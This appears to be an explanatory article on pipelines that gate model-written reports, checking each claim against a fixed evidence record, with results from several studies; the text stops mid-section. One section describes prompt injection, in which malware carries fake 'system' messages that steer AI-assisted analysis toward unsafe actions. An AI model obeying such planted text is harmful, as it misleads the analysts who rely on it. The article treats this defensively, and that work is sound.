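# Gated pipelines for model-written reports: checking every claim before it reaches the reader

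## What a gated report pipeline is and what it is meant to prevent

A gated report pipeline uses a language model to write reports, but checks each claim against a fixed body of evidence and records a decision on it before the claim can reach the reader. The model may gather material and draft freely, but it does not control what the finished report contains. Researchers have built such pipelines for uses including clinical manuscripts, explanations of financial recommendations and analyses of suspicious software. Most of this work dates from 2026, and most of it deals with small or highly structured tasks.

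A case from Australia shows the kind of error a gated pipeline is meant to prevent. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the federal government, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune. The 237-page report cost A$440,000 and reviewed the computer systems used to automate welfare penalties. According to The Independent's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, it contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment and references to academic papers that do not exist. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors, starting with a book that its supposed author had never written. The revised version dropped the quotation and disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a commercial language-model service. Deloitte did not answer when asked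 whether AI had generated the errors, so AI is only the likely cause. The government department said the recommendations had not changed.

None of these errors takes expertise to confirm. Anyone can look up a book in a library catalogue or search a judgment for a sentence attributed to it. A later Deloitte report, on merging three universities in Western Australia, also had invented references. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a finding by Guardian Australia that the report's appendix gave the total of two costs as A$399m when they add up to A$659m, though Stanciuc's outlet had not checked the figures. Anyone with a calculator could have caught that error, whether a person or a model made it. Evidently neither report had to pass checks like these before publication.

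### From evidence to report

*VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) describes a simple pipeline. A conventional optimisation program works out which credit cards would suit a household's spending, and a language model explains the result to the user. The program's output is the *evidence record*, the fixed set of results or source items that a report may draw on, each with its own identifier. For example, the item ev_5 holds the earnings and fee of one card.

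The model drafts its explanation as a series of *claims*, each a single assertion that evidence can support or fail to support. Alongside the prose, the model must supply a *claim record* for each one, which stores the claim's type, its numbers and the identifiers of its evidence as data. In Gupta's illustration, one record contains the claim that a card named us-bank-altitude-go earns $1,031.00 and carries no fee. The claim's type is "fee justification" and its evidence is ev_5.

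The claim then goes to the *gate*, which decides whether, and in what form, a claim may appear in the report. Gupta's gate is ordinary code that runs *deterministic checks*, meaning that the code is fixed and gives the same verdict every time. It looks up whether ev_5 exists, whether the card's name and the figure 1031.00 occur in the program's output, and whether ev_5 is the type of evidence that a fee claim requires. This claim passes. Another claim, that citi-strata-elite beats amex-gold on dining by $691.60, fails because amex-gold is not among the permitted names. Gupta simplified both examples from claims in the evaluation.

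A look-up cannot verify a claim that interprets a passage. Such a claim needs a *model-based check*, in which a language model or a trained classifier judges whether the evidence supports it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses both look-ups and model-based checks. For a claim that someone's savings goal for a house is $20,000, code fetches the stored value and compares it with the claim. An interpretive claim goes to a separate model call that receives only the claim and the cited passage. If the system cannot retrieve the source, it rejects the claim without further checking.

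Each check ends in a *gate decision*, which records whether a claim was accepted, downgraded or rejected, and why. A *downgraded* claim can appear only in a weaker form, for instance as a hypothesis. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* keeps rejected claims on file as well as accepted ones, so that an auditor can later see which claims the model originally made. Gupta's pipeline can also run a *repair pass*, which sends rejected claims back to the model with the error messages for one more attempt.

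*ProCARE* (2026), a design for automating studies of real-world data, writes its rule for admitting a claim $q$ as a formula, which in shortened form reads

$$\text{Admit}(q) = 1 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \text{Trace}(q) = 1 \ \text{and} \ \text{Policy}(q) = 1.$$

The trace condition holds when the claim leads back to something definite, such as a validated result, a piece of executed code or a disclosed assumption. The policy condition holds when the available support justifies that type of claim in that wording. A claim can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose a descriptive analysis finds fewer hospital admissions among patients on a certain drug. The sentence "patients on the drug had fewer admissions" meets both conditions. The sentence "the drug reduced admissions" traces to the same analysis but fails the policy condition, because a causal claim needs design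 assumptions that a descriptive analysis doesn't provide. The system removes such a claim or rewrites it as a limitation.

The last part of the pipeline is the *renderer*, ordinary program code that produces report text from claim records after the gate. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) builds the final report only from decided claim records. Gupta's system is less strict because it joins the sentences that the model wrote for each accepted claim. If one of those sentences mentions a name or number that the model left out of the claim record, no check examines that name or number.

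In a gated pipeline, a claim may reach the reader only by the *checked path*, which runs from the draft through the gate and the renderer. A *bypass* is any other route by which a claim reaches the reader, either without a gate decision or against one. The undeclared number in Gupta's prose is a small example.

### Instructions, self-review and warnings

A gated pipeline takes more work than telling the writer to be accurate, as organisations already tell their staff. In June 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the consultancy KPMG had withdrawn a report on AI agents after several organisations said its claims about them were untrue. In a statement that appears in The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*, KPMG pointed to guidelines under which its staff are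 expected to validate content and verify sources. KPMG did not confirm in the statement that AI had written the false passages, but whether or not it had, the guidelines had not stopped the report from going out.

Models do not follow such rules reliably either. Gupta gave three of them the complete evidence and lists of the permitted names and numbers, yet the gate still rejected 80.3% of the claims from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and 47.9% of those from the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gupta stresses that these percentages measure breaches of a strict format, not hallucinations in the prose. Across 150 explanations, Sonnet made one error with an evidence identifier and none with numbers, but cited the wrong type of evidence 985 times. GPT-4o-mini made 388 number errors on the same task, though some were only differences in decimal places. Good material in the prompt therefore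 helps one model much more than another, and the gate was needed to reveal the difference.

The next easiest option is to have the model review its own draft. This helps with flaws visible in the text, such as a gap in an argument. Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, argue that it fails on errors that depend on an outside fact the model doesn't have, such as whether a cited article exists. A model confident enough to invent a reference will probably still be confident in it when rereading the draft. They planted 27 defects in test material. Their deterministic checks found all 27, with no false alarms on matching clean files, while a language model with a single generic reviewing prompt found 11.

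That comparison only partly supports the argument. The reviewing model had not written the text, so the experiment did not directly test self-review. The model's misses clustered in program code, the internals of the bibliography and style, which the prose does not expose. The same team also wrote the detectors and chose the defects. Still, the experiment makes a good case for checks that consult the files and databases behind a manuscript.

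If even an excellent checker of this kind only outputs a list of warnings, an author with a deadline can publish anyway, and a model can revise some sentences and leave others unchanged. Nam and colleagues remove that choice by making each check a condition for moving on, so a failed citation audit stops the manuscript before the system assembles a submission package. They do this because errors compound when each stage treats the flawed output of the previous one as fact. The checking code could be the same in both arrangements, and the only difference is whether the next step can run when a check fails.

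Some systems enforce some of their rules and only instruct the model to follow others. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a protocol for research in economic theory with language-model agents, keeps every claim that has not cleared its checks out of the body of the paper and in a ledger of open questions. But what it calls the self-discipline gate, which requires a proof to mark every gap and cite only standard results, relies entirely on discipline in drafting, so under the definitions used here it is an instruction rather than a gate. Later checks, such as an independent numerical computation, have to catch the errors that get past it.

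### The reference monitor

The single-path requirement comes from computer security. In 1972 James P. Anderson wrote a planning study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to be able to share one computer. The study described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that sits between running programs and everything they might read, change or execute, and checks each attempt against a set of permissions. Anderson required that the system invoke the monitor on every attempt, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

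Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), turned the demand for constant invocation into a general design principle, *complete mediation*, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They were wary of designs that reuse the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since then. Similarly, if a model polishes a sentence in a report after the gate has accepted it, the gate's decision applies only to the old version, and the new one has to go through the gate again.

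Some of the requirements are easier to apply to reports than others. Constant invocation means that every part of the report that can assert something must come from a claim record with a decision attached. Santos-Grueiro warns that one uncontrolled free-text field can bypass a correct gate. Protection from tampering means that the model cannot change the evidence record or the gate's rules and decisions. In Santos-Grueiro's system, a table outside the model's reach links each identifier to its origin, so the look-up fails if the model cites an invented identifier.

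It is harder to keep a gate small enough for people to verify when it relies on a language model. The 21 detectors that Nam and colleagues wrote use only Python's standard library, so a reviewer can read any of them from beginning to end. Nobody can read a language model that way. When a gate uses a model to check claims, people can still verify the surrounding code, which gets a verdict for each claim, stores it and acts on it, but they cannot verify the verdict itself by inspection.

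Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that a system refuse access unless it finds explicit permission. A pipeline follows this advice if it *fails closed*, meaning it withholds output whenever a check fails, times out or is inconclusive.

The analogy with a reference monitor is limited, because a reference monitor looks up a permission that somebody has already granted, while a gate often has to judge whether a passage supports a sentence. Complete mediation ensures that every claim gets a verdict, but not that the verdict is correct.

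### Honest mistakes and hostile sources

Gupta's gate deals with unintentional mistakes that a model makes when its source material isn't meant to mislead it. The model may cite a card that does not exist, round a figure so far that its meaning changes, or report a gain as a loss. Even crude checks catch many of these errors, because an invented identifier is unlikely to match a real one by chance.

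Santos-Grueiro studies a harder situation, in which somebody has shaped the source material to mislead the analysis. The setting is reverse engineering, which means finding out what a compiled program does, often because it may be malware. The analyst's tools extract text that the program's creator chose and pass it to a language model. Santos-Grueiro cites security researchers at SentinelLABS, who found a piece of Mac malware carrying 3.5 kilobytes of fake "system" messages meant to steer AI-assisted analysis away.

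In one experiment, Santos-Grueiro planted text in 20 harmless programs and had two models analyse them. The models proposed the unsafe action the text was designed to provoke in 35 of 40 cases, and in none of the 40 cases without planted text. Presenting the program's contents strictly as data, apart from the analyst's instructions, reduced that number to 15. A deterministic check on proposed actions then refused all 15 and allowed all 40 legitimate requests. The programs were synthetic, and the experiment tested actions rather than sentences in a report, but it shows that careful presentation alone can reduce failures without eliminating them.

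Hostile material can also pass checks that work well against honest mistakes. If a planted phrase appears in the output of three different tools, a model can cite three genuine items for a false claim, and every look-up succeeds. To detect this, the gate needs each item's *provenance*, the record of where it came from and what it was derived from. In this example, the provenance traces all three items to the same place in the attacker's file.

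### Support and truth

In all of these systems, the gate tests whether the evidence record supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. If someone entered a savings goal of $20,000 into the budgeting system by mistake, the claim that the goal is $20,000 will match the stored value and pass.

The KPMG report had problems of both sorts. The Indian Express reported that GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, compared the report's 45 citations with their sources and found that only 5 pointed correctly to the source they named. A gate with the cited documents in its evidence record could have caught many of these failures of support. UBS, the National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London objected on different grounds. They knew how they used AI and said the report's account of it was untrue or misleading. A gate would have passed the false statement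 about UBS if the report had cited a press article that made the same statement.

The pipeline also leaves out true statements that nothing in the evidence record supports, which is a drawback for users who want background and interpretation along with the checked facts.

The usual measures of a gate's performance use the same standard. *Residual error* is the share of claims in the released report that are unsupported, and a *false rejection* is a supported claim that the gate rejects. Gupta found a few false rejections in a small study with human raters. On four items, all three raters accepted values that the gate had rejected, mainly because the code treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different numbers. Neither measure would detect a fault in the optimisation program that picks the cards, so Gupta relies on a separate validation of that program with data from 1,000 real households, in which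 its results had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the best possible portfolios.

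## Fixing the claims and evidence before the prose is written

A gate compares claims with evidence, so a pipeline needs a record of both before it can check anything. Fixing the evidence is mostly clerical work. A program assembles the record and locks it. Gupta's code also computes a digest of the evidence, a short string that changes if any item changes. An auditor can compare digests to confirm that two runs used the same evidence.

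The work takes much longer when the raw material is messy. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) prepared a public Android dataset so that language models could write forensic reports about it. Their extraction software produced about 361,000 records. They selected 26 sets of these records, made 702 decisions about which fields and timestamps could support a factual statement, and ended up with 2,192 facts, each with its own identifier.

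They gave these facts to three models and told them to use nothing else and to cite the evidence. Each model's report included all 27 facts the researchers were looking for, but the evidence contradicted or failed to support 23% of the claims in the three reports. The researchers also tested the models on data from an old LG phone. Under the study's rules, that data justified no findings, yet the models made 48 factual claims about the phone. The study covers only six reports, and the researchers labelled the claims themselves, so the percentages may not carry over to other models. Still, freezing the evidence did not stop these models from making claims it didn't support, so a pipeline has to fix the claims as well.

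### Who creates the claim records

Gupta has the model declare its own claims. This takes only one call and lets the model attach evidence to each sentence as it writes, but undeclared statements go unchecked.

Another option is to let the model write freely and then extract the claims from the finished draft, usually with a second language model. Extraction works on any text, including text a person wrote, and it can pick up statements the writer would never have declared.

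Good extractors rarely make claims up. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduces Claimify, an extractor that also detects when a sentence is ambiguous and the context doesn't resolve it. The source text implied 99% of the claims that Claimify extracted. Missed claims are a bigger problem. *Peerify* (2026) compared extractors on peer reviews of scientific papers using the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted claims that are correct with the share of the text's claims that the extractor finds. GPT-5-mini scored 0.915 and the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 0.707, mainly because it missed more claims. *Peerify* still used the smaller model because extraction requires many calls and larger models cost more. In a gated pipeline, that choice would be risky because any claim the extractor misses reaches the reader unchecked.

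Extractors also disagree about where one claim ends and the next begins. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a system for checking medical answers, includes a manual inspection of 50 sets of extracted claims. In 12 of them the extractor had split one fact into several claims, in 8 it had merged several facts into one, and in 3 it had added a claim that the answer did not contain. Splitting does little harm beyond inflating the number of claims. Merging is worse for a gate, because a merged claim gets a single verdict even though it may be only partly right.

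The lists of extracted claims also vary between runs. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran the same extraction and scoring software twice on the same responses. The two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses. A pipeline that relies on extraction could therefore make different decisions about the same draft each time it runs, even if every later check is deterministic. Two of the researchers also reviewed 300 extracted claims and agreed that 24 were not claims at all.

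The remaining option is to have code build the claim records from the evidence before any prose exists, so that no claims have to be extracted from the text or declared by the model. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a design from the World Bank, applies this to statistics. A database query returns a set of ready-made claims, such as clm_7ef6, which records the Philippines' GDP growth of 5.7% in 2024. The model writes the answer and tags each number with the identifier of its claim. Code then compares each tagged number with its claim and puts a verification mark next to those that match. If the model writes 5.7 without a tag, the number still appears, but without a mark. Solatorio acknowledges that models may often forget the tags. For untagged numbers, the design therefore provides a warning, the missing mark, but no gate to stop them from reaching the reader.

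Building claims in advance works well when the evidence is already structured results and somebody can list the kinds of claims a report might need. It works much less well for interviews or legal documents, because code can't tell what they assert. Pipelines for such material mostly have to rely on declared or extracted claims, and will miss some.

### What a claim record contains

The simplest records, such as those in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, contain only the claim, the type of evidence and a locator that the code uses to find the source. That is enough to check a stored savings goal. Statistical claims need more fields, because a sentence can contain the right number and still misstate the claim. The table lists the fields that a full record would need.

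| Field | What it holds | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim identifier | A label that the program assigns | Code cannot match a sentence to its gate decision |
| Type | For example comparison, causal claim or limitation | The gate cannot tell which rules apply |
| Standard text | The claim in one fixed wording | Two runs may express it differently |
| Evidence identifiers | The results or passages behind the claim | The gate has to search for support |
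| Numbers and units | The exact values | A percentage can turn into a number of people |
| Subject and time | For example a country and a year | A correct figure can end up with the wrong country |
| Direction | Increase, decrease or no clear change | A rise can become a fall with the same numbers |
| Permitted strength | How firmly the report may state the claim | A tentative association can become a firm conclusion |
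| Decision and reason | The result of the gate | An auditor cannot see why a claim appeared |

When the evidence is text, the last row needs more detail. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) describes a workflow for authors who write with AI assistance. The workflow records whether the evidence for each claim supports it, contradicts it, is mixed or is missing. Each record also has a confidence value, a short rationale and a flag that sends doubtful claims back to the author.

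The program has to issue the identifiers, because if the model issued them, it could give an invented source a valid reference. Program-issued identifiers also let code fetch the original value instead of relying on the model's copy.

Models can still miscopy these identifiers. In the Android study, Das and colleagues counted 168 valid citations out of 189 required for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 145 out of 189 for Qwen3-235B and none out of 135 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. All three reports still included every required fact. Some invalid citations may have pointed to a real item in the wrong form, while others may have referred to nothing in the evidence. Gupta's models made far fewer such mistakes, at most 6 each over 150 explanations. The error rate evidently depends a lot on the model and the task, but looking up the identifier takes almost no compute either way.

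### Valid format, missing content

Even when given the right fields, a model may not fill them in. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that summarized shift logs, the notes industrial operators leave for the next crew. The model received an entire log and had to produce the whole summary in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. Every output was valid JSON, but none met the data contract, which required certain sections to be present and non-empty.

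The model had left out sections or returned them empty, with no obvious pattern. A crew member reading such a summary could not tell whether the shift had been quiet or the model had dropped the events. All of these summaries would have passed a format check.

The team then listed every field of the summary in a spreadsheet and checked whether the log already contained its value. It did for more than half of the fields, including timestamps, entry identifiers, severity levels and the operators' descriptions. Code now copies those values. The model answers only narrower questions, such as which section an entry belongs in or whether a problem was still active at the end of the shift, and it attaches each answer to the log entry's identifier. Code then assembles the summary by adding the model's answers to the original entries. If the model returns a different severity level from the operator's,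 the code keeps the operator's and records the discrepancy.

The new version met the contract for 47% of 15 synthetic logs. In every failing log, the operator had recorded no system conditions, so the code had nothing to put in the required sections and left them empty. The team changed the code to record in those sections what it had examined and that it had found nothing. This and similar fixes raised the figure to 73% and then to 100%.

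The 100% result means only that every required section had some content. The test did not measure whether the model had classified the entries correctly, and the team improved the code on the same 15 logs that it used for the final score. Microsoft did verify that the copied fields matched the source every time, as one would expect from copying. In the final step, the model still has to link each conclusion to its source records after the summary is complete, and Microsoft describes that step as the least validated.

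### Choosing content and choosing words

Microsoft's spreadsheet separated decisions about facts from decisions that need interpretation. Before language models, people who built text generators similarly separated what to communicate from how to word it. Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale set out the standard version in their textbook *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* (2000). As *Natural Language Generation* (2025) summarises it, a system first decides what information to communicate and how to order it. It then chooses words, decides how to refer to things, combines pieces of information into sentences and finally produces the text. Reiter had already observed in a 1996 paper, also titled *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*, that almost all practical systems treated choosing content as a separate task.

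*Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2017) illustrates the steps with reports on newborn babies in intensive care. The system first selects important events from the monitoring data, such as spells of low heart rate. It then puts them in order and plans a sentence for each before choosing any words.

A language model that receives the data and writes the report in one step decides what to say and how to say it at the same time. Deciding the content first, as older systems did, gives some control over it, but not quite enough for statistics. A system can select the right result and still describe an increase as a decrease, leave out a condition or state a weak finding too strongly.

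### Claim-locked reporting

*Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes *claim-locked reporting*, a pipeline that fixes the claims and their evidence before the model writes. Code turns statistical results from an earlier analysis into a *claim ledger*, a list of claims with fixed numbers, evidence, direction and permitted strength. The model then writes only the prose that connects the claims.

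Their main test case concerns obesity and the brain. The researchers had brain scans from 248 obese people and 180 people of normal weight. For each pair of brain regions, they measured how closely activity in the two regions rises and falls together, which is known as functional connectivity. With 246 regions there are $246 \times 245 / 2 = 30{,}135$ pairs. The two groups differed significantly in 10,041 of these connections, about a third of the total. After the researchers adjusted for body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, only 8 were left, a drop of

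$$\frac{10{,}041 - 8}{10{,}041} \approx 99.9\%.$$

The drop makes sense because the researchers used BMI to assign people to the groups, with those at 30 or more in the obese group and those below 25 in the comparison group. The adjusted analysis therefore tests whether being in the obese group matters beyond BMI itself, and it finds almost no sign of that. This doesn't rule out a link between weight and connectivity, but a report that presents the 10,041 connections as an independent effect of obesity would mislead its readers, even though the number is accurate.

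The pipeline handles this in five steps.

1. The *claim builder* creates a single claim that contains both counts, the 99.9% drop and pointers to both analyses. Its direction field records that the effect disappears after adjustment for BMI. The builder creates a claim only if every required field leads back to an actual result.
2. The *risk auditor* compares the claim with a fixed list of statistical hazards. Here it attaches a tag for circularity between the group and the BMI variable. It cannot edit the claim.
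3. The *policy controller* acts on the tag. It lowers the claim's permitted strength to "cautious" and bans the phrases "independent obesity effect" and "obesity-specific mechanism". It can lower a claim's strength but never raise it, and it can keep a claim out of the report altogether.
4. The *renderer* prints the counts and the direction straight from the ledger. Since both counts belong to one claim, it never prints the larger one alone.
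5. The model writes short paragraphs around this material, for instance to explain that the difference between the groups largely reflects variation in BMI. If it omits a required section or returns output in the wrong form, the system produces no report.

The auditor and the controller act as the gate, and in this case they downgrade the claim. The pipeline has a weak spot in its last step. The model is given the list of banned phrases as an instruction, but Fan and colleagues describe no later check for those phrases in the connecting paragraphs. The model could also repeat the larger count in those paragraphs without the smaller one.

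*SGDB* (2026), a system that reports on logical anomalies in images, closes part of this gap. Its language model receives the evidence identifiers and relations in words, but code inserts all the measurements. Code then rejects the model's text if it contains any numerals, cites evidence that isn't allowed, leaves out a selected item or changes the system's decision. If the text is rejected, the system keeps the structured record and omits the prose. The checks rejected all 50 outputs that the developers deliberately corrupted. The rules target these kinds of corruption, so the test confirms that the code works but doesn't measure how often it would miss a subtler distortion.

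### How claim-locked reports compare

Fan and colleagues compared seven methods, all of which received the same statistical results. In five of them, the model writes the whole report. Four of these give the model either a general instruction to use the evidence, explicit instructions to be accurate, a fixed output structure, or labelled blocks of evidence to cite. In the fifth, a second call revises the model's draft. In the sixth method, a hybrid template, the model picks the values for predefined slots and code writes them out. The seventh is claim-locked reporting.

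For the brain study, the researchers used two language models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and added a second group of participants from a public dataset. With five runs for each combination, every method produced 20 reports. The main measure is whether repeated runs contain the same numbers. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of numbers in two reports, their overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

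Suppose one report contains the numbers 10,041, 8 and 428, and another contains only 10,041 and 428. They share two of the three numbers, so the overlap is 67%. The measure is fairly lenient, since two numbers within 5% of each other count as the same.

The table gives the main results for the brain reports and for a second test on clinical trials. "Strong sentences" contain words like "robust" or "causal" and no qualifying word. "Flagged numbers" are numbers that code could not match to the evidence. Both are averages per report. "Reversed" is the share of clinical reports with a clear direction that got it wrong, in a smaller sample that people checked.

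| Method | Brain: same numbers | Brain: strong sentences | Trials: same numbers | Trials: flagged numbers | Trials: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 32.3% | 2.95 | 74.7% | 0.27 | 12.0% |
| Accuracy instructions | 26.0% | 1.95 | 85.9% | 0.25 | 8.9% |
| Fixed structure | 22.0% | 1.85 | 90.0% | 0.25 | 11.2% |
| Labelled evidence | 24.1% | 1.50 | 73.2% | 0.23 | 5.6% |
| Revision by second call | 15.2% | 2.75 | 74.8% | 0.24 | 10.1% |
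| Hybrid template | 61.1% | 2.25 | 79.5% | 0.11 | 14.3% |
| Claim-locked | 98.5% | 0.75 | 100.0% | 0.23 | 0.0% |

The 98.5% is unsurprising by itself, because code that prints the same ledger will print the same numbers. The comparison with the template is more informative, because code prints the numbers there too. The template reached only 61.1% because the model kept choosing different numbers to fill it. The 37.4-point gap is large, but the estimate is imprecise with so few reports (95% confidence interval 15.1 to 59.7 points). Revising a finished draft gave the least consistent reports, because the second call added new material to a draft that already varied.

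A report can repeat the same mistake every time, so Fan and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient. They had four reviewers examine extracts from the brain reports without knowing which method had produced them. The reviewers counted an average of 0.53 pieces of unsupported content in each claim-locked report, 1.65 in each free-form report and 2.33 in each template report. The template made the numbers more consistent than free writing did, but it also left more unsupported content.

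To see which parts of the pipeline mattered, the researchers added them one at a time. With only the claim builder, and the model still writing out the numbers, consistency in the brain reports was 85.0%, which is 23.9 points above the template. Adding the renderer, so that code printed the numbers, raised consistency another 13 points to 98.0%. Choosing the claims in advance therefore improved consistency more than having code print the numbers. Adding the risk auditor and policy controller hardly changed consistency but reduced the number of strong sentences from 1.40 to 0.75 per report. Some strong sentences remained, which suggests that the model does not always follow the limits on its wording.

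Claim-locked reporting also used the fewest resources of the four methods measured. With DeepSeek, a report used 12,482 input tokens and 4,209 output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and took a median of 77 seconds. Free-form reports took 112 seconds, template reports 124 and reports with a second revising call 295. These figures exclude setup work. For each new field, someone has to write the types of claims, the list of permitted names and the rules for spotting risks.

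### The clinical-trial test

The second test used 200 records from Evidence Inference 2.0, a public collection of questions about published clinical trials. In each record, human annotators had marked the relevant passage and whether the treatment significantly increased or decreased the outcome. Two runs with each of the two models gave 800 reports per method. These reports are short and contain few numbers, so even ordinary prompting gave fairly consistent results. Claim-locked reporting reached 100%, 20.5 points better than the template.

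The template did better on flagged numbers, though, with 0.11 per report against 0.23 for claim-locked reports. Fan and colleagues had designed the check to flag too much, so they checked the flags by hand for three of the methods. Of the 181 flags in claim-locked reports, 180 were harmless mismatches, such as metadata, and one was a parsing error. The template had only 89 flags, but 20 of them were statistical results that did not exist in the evidence, which amounts to 2.5% of its reports. The figure for free-form reports was 5.9%.

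This reversal of the original ranking is plausible because when a ledger's numbers come from the evidence, there is little opportunity to invent any. But the researchers do not report whether the people who sorted the flags knew which method each flag came from. This matters because the sorting overturned a result unfavorable to the researchers' own method.

A blinded reviewer read 120 reports for each method, based on 30 of the trials, and judged whether each report preserved the annotated direction, reversed it or left it unclear. None of the claim-locked reports reversed it, though 4 were unclear. Reversal rates for the other methods ranged from 5.6% to 14.3%, and the template had the highest. A second reviewer agreed with the first on 49 of 50 reports. This audit deserves more weight than the two automatic factuality scores the researchers also tried, one of which ranked claim-locked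 reporting last and the other first.

However, the audit tested only whether a method passes on a direction that somebody has already established. The pipeline copied the annotators' label into the ledger before writing. If a system had to work out the direction from the article itself and got it wrong, claim-locking would repeat the error in every report. The test also left out every trial with no significant difference, where a writer may be tempted to suggest that a treatment worked. Fan and colleagues write that the ledger would need a neutral state for those trials, one that rules out any wording that implies a benefit.

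## Choosing a check for each kind of claim

Once a pipeline has fixed its claims and evidence, someone has to choose how the gate will check each claim. For each claim, Nam and colleagues use the check that takes the fewest resources but can still settle the question. Code should therefore handle look-ups and sums, and a model should check only what needs interpretation.

A single sentence can need several checks. Suppose a report says that a shop's sales rose 12% to $4.10 million because it moved to a busier street, and cites the shop's annual accounts. Code can confirm that the accounts are in the evidence record, that they give sales of $4.10 million, and that the increase from the previous year's $3.66 million is

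$$\frac{4.10 - 3.66}{3.66} \approx 12.0\%.$$

Code can't check whether the accounts attribute the rise to the move, but a model can read the relevant passage and judge that. If the report also calls the move wise, the accounts can't show whether it was, so a person should decide whether to keep the sentence.

| Question about the claim | Cheapest check that can settle it | What the check leaves open |
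|---|---|---|
| Does the cited source exist? | Look-up in the evidence record or a library database | Whether the source supports the claim |
| Does the number match? | Comparison with the stored value | Whether the sentence describes the number correctly |
| Is the total or percentage right? | Recalculation | Whether the right figures went into it |
| Is the quotation exact? | Text search | Whether it misleads out of context |
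| Does the passage support the paraphrase? | Model | Whether the passage is true |
| Does the claim go further than the evidence? | Model, with word lists for obvious cases | Whether the evidence itself is sound |
| Is the recommendation sensible? | Person | Whether another expert would agree |

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) divides the checking of web citations between code and language models. Code requests the cited address and passes the citation if the server returns a page. Language models then judge whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim.

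It makes sense to run the code first, since a claim that fails a look-up needs no further checking. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) use this order in a system that answers multi-step questions, with a model judging only what the code has passed. In their pilot of 47 runs, code made eight of the nine corrections. They also point out that a deterministic check is repeatable but not necessarily correct, because it passes any error its rule doesn't cover.

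### What code can check in a manuscript

MedSci Skills, the toolkit that Nam and colleagues built for clinical manuscripts, groups its 21 detectors into five families. The detectors run between stages of the work, and the draft stops if one finds a problem. The table gives one check from each family and breaks down the results of a test in which the code found all 27 planted defects.

| Family | Example of a check | Defects planted | Found by the prompted model |
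|---|---|---|---|
| Citations and references | Do the authors match the database entry? | 3 | 1 |
| Numbers and study groups | Do the exclusions add up to the final sample? | 3 | 2 |
| Confounding and scope | Does the conclusion fit the study design? | 1 | 1 |
| Reporting guidelines | Has the manuscript named the right guideline? | 6 | 5 |
| Style and process | Does the analysis script contain a fixed file path? | 14 | 2 |

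The totals, 27 against 11, make the model look worse than it was. Fourteen of the 27 defects belong to the last family, style. Five of those were in analysis scripts, and nine were breaches of style conventions, such as too many dashes, that a general reviewer has little reason to treat as errors. Two citation defects were in the bibliography file, which, like the scripts, is hard to check from the prose alone. The model found 9 of the remaining 11 defects. It did well on errors that a careful reader could see, such as a conclusion that goes beyond what the study design allows.

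The test also did not cover invented references, the error that embarrassed Deloitte. Detecting them requires a live look-up in a database such as PubMed, and the researchers did not run the two tests that needed a look-up.

Nam and colleagues also had the toolkit produce three complete manuscripts from public data. The detectors found real problems, including a conclusion about prognosis in a study that had observed its participants only once. They also raised a false alarm in that study, which concerned obesity and diabetes. One detector checks whether a study has dealt with confounding, meaning other factors that could explain the link. It looks for a table that compares people with and without the exposure, in this case obesity. The study's table compared people with and without diabetes, so the detector fired even though the analysis had adjusted for the confounder. The toolkit raised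 two more false alarms when the team ran it on their own paper. One detector flagged prognostic claims that the paper mentions only as examples of errors.

Numerical claims often cannot be checked by looking for the same number in a results table. Of the 136 in the three manuscripts, code traced 74 (54%) to an identical table value. Another 48 (35%) were rounded or derived from table values, and 14 (10%) could not be traced to any. A gate that required exact matches would reject nearly half of the numbers, many of them correct. The gate needs rules for rounding, and the claim record needs to include the formula for each derived number.

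Comparing numbers is harder still when the source is ordinary prose. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested a commercial claim checker with a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. The rule rejected 29 unsupported claims, but also 107 supported ones. This is partly because the test contained far more supported claims, but such a rule is still much safer with stored values than with free text.

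### Checking the input before the model writes

A pipeline can prevent some errors before the model writes anything. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that helps a German expert witness write reports on damaged medical devices for insurers and courts. Confidential case data must stay on local machines, so the system uses a small model trained further on 899 earlier reports. The model may invent details that are missing from its input, so HAIMEDA checks the input first and doesn't call the model if essential information is missing.

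Before the model describes the damage, the input must contain one of two combinations of facts:

$$(\text{device type} \land \text{serial number} \land \text{category}) \lor (\text{category} \land \text{damage description} \land \text{party involved})$$

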